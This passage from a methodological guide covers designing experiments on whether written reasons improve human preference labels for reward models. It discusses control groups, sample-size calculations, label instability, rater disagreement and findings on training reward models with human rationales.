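| Delay, then label | Wait as long as writing a reason would take, then choose |

When raters write a reason only after their label is locked, any difference between their labels and those of the labels-only group must come from expecting to explain themselves. Raters who write first might choose differently because they spend longer on each pair, so the study needs a delay group that waits before choosing but writes nothing. If the delay group makes as few mistakes as the raters who write first, a timer would reduce mistakes as much as asking for written reasons.

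To set the delay, the software can match each rater who waits with one who writes, and keep the waiting rater's choice buttons inactive for as long as the writer took on the same pair of answers. The match is imperfect because the waiting rater doesn't have to type. She has more time to study the answers, but she may spend it on something else.

Raters should not see the answer key, because feedback would train them during the study. This happened to the participants in Clark and colleagues' study who practiced on texts and were given the right answers. Each rater should also get a few pairs in which both answers are correct but differ in length or tone. These pairs make the job feel less like a test and show whether giving reasons changes judgments of style.

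### What to measure

The main outcome is the share of known-answer pairs on which raters choose the wrong answer. To measure the effect of length, the researcher makes the wrong answer the longer one in half of these pairs and the shorter one in the other half. If raters choose it 50% of the time when it is longer and 30% when it is shorter, the effect is 20 percentage points. The researcher measures the effect of tone the same way, making every combination of length and tone equally common so that the confident answers aren't also the long ones. These figures don't show whether raters like longer answers or are misled by them, so a separate group should judge only which answer is correct.

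The software should record the time before the label separately from the time spent typing. A rater who writes reasons after labelling may take a minute longer per pair without reading the answers any more closely.

Dropout can produce a false improvement. Suppose one rater in five is careless and chooses the wrong answer 60% of the time, while the others do so 35% of the time. The overall rate is 40%. If the careless raters quit when they see a text box, the rate falls to 35%, although nobody has judged anything differently. Asking everyone to write a few sentences before the random assignment lets people who hate typing leave early. The researcher should also report how many raters left each group and keep the labels they gave before leaving.

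### How many raters the study needs

Let p₁ be the share of wrong choices without reasons and p₂ the share with them. The usual approximation for the number of judgments in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For a fall from 40% to 30%,

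n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353

This assumes that every judgment is independent, but a rater who gets one pair wrong is more likely to get others wrong. If each rater judges m pairs and her judgments correlate at ρ, the researcher has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 pairs and a correlation of 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, so each group needs about 689 judgments from 35 raters. Four groups would need 140 raters.

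The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption that a pilot should test. At 0.10, each group would need 52 raters. Giving each rater fewer pairs reduces the multiplier. With ten pairs each and a correlation of 0.05, each group needs only about 512 judgments, but they have to come from 52 people.

Smaller effects take far more judgments to detect. A fall from 40% to 35% requires about 2,861 judgments from 144 raters in each group, roughly four times as many as a ten-point fall. A researcher who compares each of the other three groups with the labels-only group also has three chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% risk among the three comparisons raises the number of raters needed to detect a ten-point fall from 35 per group to 46.

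The effect of length is harder to measure than the share of wrong choices because it is a difference between two halves of the data. Testing whether writing reasons reduces it from 20 points to 10 would take roughly 1,400 judgments from 70 raters in each group. The multiplier hardly matters here, since each rater judges both kinds of pair and her general carelessness cancels out. A study with 35 raters per group could therefore detect a substantial fall in mistakes without being able to show that weaker reliance on length caused it.

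None of these calculations accounts for the choice of pairs. If all the raters judge the same 20 pairs, the result may depend on something peculiar to those 20. It is better to write 100 or more pairs and give each rater a random selection.

### Labels change even when nobody asks for a reason

If a study asks raters to label a pair, write a reason and then label it again, it also needs repeat labels from raters who did nothing in between, because people often change their labels anyway. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who judged pairs again after three days, without writing reasons, kept the same preference only 68.0% of the time. Only change beyond the comparison group's rate counts as an effect of giving reasons.

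The baseline matters most when a researcher returns only to the wrong labels. If raters choose the correct answer 60% of the time, independently on each occasion, and reconsider only the pairs they got wrong, they will get about 60% of those right the second time. Any exercise in between would appear to have corrected most of the mistakes, even if it had no effect. The second round should therefore also include a random sample of the correct labels, because raters will change some of those to wrong ones.

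The 68.0% is a poor guide to what to expect from another study. It comes from ten people, and even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points. Participants compared two answers to each of their own past questions, one written with access to personal details about them and one without, so neither answer had to be factually wrong. The researchers also counted a move to "about the same" as a change. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had marked "much better" and 58.6% of those they had marked "slightly better", but this difference could be due to chance.

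*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, reports a figure that looks more reassuring. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 participants who completed at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when nearly every detail favored the same patient.

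The two studies measure different things, though. Someone who picks A 80% of the time departs from her usual choice 20% of the time, but two of her choices taken at random will match only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. So the hardest kidney choices may have been about as unstable as the choices in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and two choices on the easiest would have matched about 89% of the time.

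Other tasks produce steadier judgments. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two answers were on a five-point scale, then, after a substantial delay, rated some pairs again with the answers in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality, but one point is also a lenient threshold, since on a preference scale a one-point change could take a rater from "slightly better" to "about the same".

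A study of reasons should therefore collect its own baseline, using the same pairs and raters from the same pool. Each rater could return after three days to judge five of her 20 pairs again, with the order of the answers reversed and her earlier choices hidden. Many won't return. Of the 1,227 people who passed Keswani and colleagues' attention checks, only 132 completed all five sessions. The baseline will cover only the raters who return, so the researcher should check whether their first labels resemble everyone else's.

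### Reading a label together with its reason

The comparison between groups shows what a form does on average. To interpret a particular rater's label, a researcher can combine her reason, the answer key and her repeat label:

| Evidence | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| She chooses the more detailed answer both times and says she enjoys the detail for its own sake | She prefers detail |
| She says the wrong answer is more accurate and reports no check | She made a mistake |
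| She reports a check that led her to the wrong answer | The task was too hard for her, at least with the time and sources she had |
| Her reason is vague, or her label changes | Unclear |

A rater who makes the same choice each time may be repeating a mistake. If she always takes length as a sign of accuracy, she will keep choosing the long answer, and she may write that she likes detail because she has never separated detail from accuracy. It is safer to conclude that she really prefers detail if she has also said, when asked directly, that the other answer is more likely to be correct. Repeating the comparison only once is also a weak test, since a rater who picks at random will give the same label twice half the time. With a third round, all her labels will match only a quarter of the time.

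When a rater writes that she chose a response because it was "more accurate" and it wasn't, she may be using a stock phrase, or she may have checked without saying so. Even if she meant it, her reason doesn't show what misled her. The effect of length and tone across the whole group suggests how much those cues matter, but it can't show what happened on this pair.

A check can fail even when the task isn't too hard. Suppose the Singapore rater names the page where she read 8 pm. If that page has the wrong time, the problem is her source. If it shows 5 am, she was careless or never checked it.

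An unstable label does suggest that the rater had no firm preference, so calling the last row of the table unclear may seem too cautious. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that some labels express no preference at all, because people will answer a question even when they have no opinion. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Other people form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, and would form a different one if the question were worded differently. Still others misunderstand the task or don't read carefully. Only the remaining labels reflect a genuine preference, which may be weak.

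Ghafouri and colleagues describe a participant in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, who saw the same reply to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. They found 44 cases in which someone had scored an identical reply at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences formed on the spot, four as failures to understand or read the task, and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

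These proportions apply only to ratings that had already proved inconsistent, so they don't show that 57% of all labels are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues also relied largely on topic to separate non-attitudes from preferences formed on the spot. They counted an erratic score for a greeting as a non-attitude because they saw nothing in a greeting to have a view about. But a participant might have found the reply friendly one day and generic the next, and her written reasons could have shown that.

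Discarding the unstable raters can change the result. In another dataset, where people scored how harmful requests were from 0 to 100, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half had given scores about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency isn't random noise, though part of the gap may be due to the scale, since someone who scores everything 100 is perfectly consistent. They leave open whether removing or downweighting inconsistent raters would improve a reward model. They also accept that a rater who picks A three times in four has a weak preference that may be worth training on, even though two of her labels for the same comparison would match only 62.5% of the time.

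### When raters disagree with each other

If several people judge the same pair, their disagreement is further evidence. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which three to five people had judged each pair. Raters disagreed about which answer was better on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. The researchers read samples of these disagreements and sorted the causes into ten categories, allowing more than one cause per disagreement.

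| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |
| Refusing on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Saying the task is beyond the model | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
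| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

*Diverging Preferences* concludes that most disagreements reflect individual tastes rather than raters' mistakes. Its categories of disagreement are a useful checklist for any project, but the conclusion goes too far for a study of heuristics. The paper treats a disagreement about length as a matter of taste. One rater may have preferred the longer answer because she thought it was more accurate, which would make the disagreement partly about facts. Her written reason might help show whether she thought so, and a known-answer pair would show it more reliably.

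The error figures of 14% and 24% also come only from pairs on which raters disagreed, so they can't show how often raters choose wrong answers. If all three raters choose an answer that wrongly gives the time in Singapore as 8 pm, the pair never enters the sample.

### Revising instructions and relabeling

Each reading calls for a different remedy. If raters enjoy detail and the developer wants short answers, the instructions should state that short answers are preferred. If raters often write "more accurate" without checking, the instructions can require a check on factual questions and allow paid time for it. If they check but still get the facts wrong, they need better sources or more expertise. If they disagree because a request could mean two things, the instructions should state which meaning to assume, or whether to prefer an answer that asks for clarification.

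New raters should then try the revised instructions on known-answer pairs, because their reasons could change without any improvement in their choices.

Relabeling is useful when the first label was probably a mistake. The second raters shouldn't see the first label or reason, which could sway them, and they should also receive some pairs whose labels nobody suspects are wrong. When raters differ in taste, a new label would only add another person's taste. It makes more sense to keep both labels than to replace them with the majority's choice, because *Diverging Preferences* found that ordinary reward models favored one answer about as decisively when raters disagreed as when they agreed.

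A rater can also review her own reasons. *VariErr NLI* (2024) describes a dataset in which four people judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained each label in one sentence, producing 1,933 pairs of labels and explanations for 500 items. According to *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), the same four people judged the pooled explanations two months later without knowing who had written them. A preference project could do the same. If a rater rejects her own explanation, the label was probably a mistake. If she accepts it and others don't, they probably disagree about what makes a good answer. The delay should be long because she may recognize her own writing and defend it.

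### Training reward models on the reasons

Training a model on the reasons raters write may not help. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiment at Nvidia, models that wrote justifications scored 88.1 on RewardBench, against 90.0 for models that only named the better answer. The loss came mostly from mathematics and programming, where they scored 84.9 against 90.9. On difficult conversational questions, the models that wrote justifications did slightly better, at 82.2 against 80.0. Training on one justification per pair instead of up to three lowered their overall score to 86.1. Ordinary reward models, which only give each answer a number, did better than both kinds of model, and the best scored 94.1.

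Work from 2026 is more favorable to reasons. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to break the written reasons in HelpSteer3 into separate points. They asked 19 language models to judge the same pairs and list their own reasons. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the human points. In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the same answer as the human expert, partly because that answer had the heading "Under 100 Characters". The larger o3 also chose it, and pointed out that the other answer broke the limit. Labels alone would have recorded both models' choices as equally good, although o3-mini had relied on a surface cue.

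The researchers then trained models with a reward equal to the label score (1 if correct, 0 if not) multiplied by a score for how well the model's reasons matched the human ones, so a correct label with poor reasons earned a low reward. Compared with training on labels alone, this raised accuracy by about 3 points on RM-Bench and 7 on JudgeBench, two tests of how well models judge answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that rewarding a match with people's main criticisms worked better than rewarding correct labels alone. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the soundness of a reward model's reasons helps predict how well RLHF will turn out, even after accounting for the model's accuracy on labels.

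The training method may explain the difference from 2024. The Nvidia models learned to reproduce the raters' justifications word by word, including digressions. The later models wrote their own reasons and were rewarded for making the same points as the raters. But the later projects also used different data and starting models, so the comparison doesn't prove that the method was responsible.

All three of the 2026 projects use a reference set of reasons as the standard, so a mistaken reason becomes part of what the model learns. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* filters out generic remarks, so it would remove "A is better" but might keep "A gives the correct time, 8 pm", which is specific but false. If it did, a model that objected to 8 pm would lose reward for not matching the human reason.

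Training on bad reasons can make a model much worse. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, trained language models on preference labels together with machine-written reasons, most of them from the same model they were training. When they shuffled the reasons so that each belonged to a different pair, the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with one trained on the original reasons. When they reversed the meaning of the reasons, it won 10%. GPT-4o judged these comparisons, so the results show what a language model prefers. On one dataset, adding reasons also cut the average answer length from 2,021 to 364, and the researchers note that answers became much shorter when the reasons mentioned conciseness. Reasons that praise detail could plausibly make answers longer.

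*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's reasons are valid and support its verdict, without using human reasons. This removes the raters' mistakes, but also what they know about their own tastes. A developer who wants to keep the human reasons could first split them into separate claims. *RLBFF* (2025) does something similar by turning written feedback into principles that an answer either meets or doesn't, with the supporting passage highlighted. The Singapore reasons would become "gives the correct time" and "explains time zones". The developer could look up the first and correct it before training, and keep the second as a record of what the rater liked.
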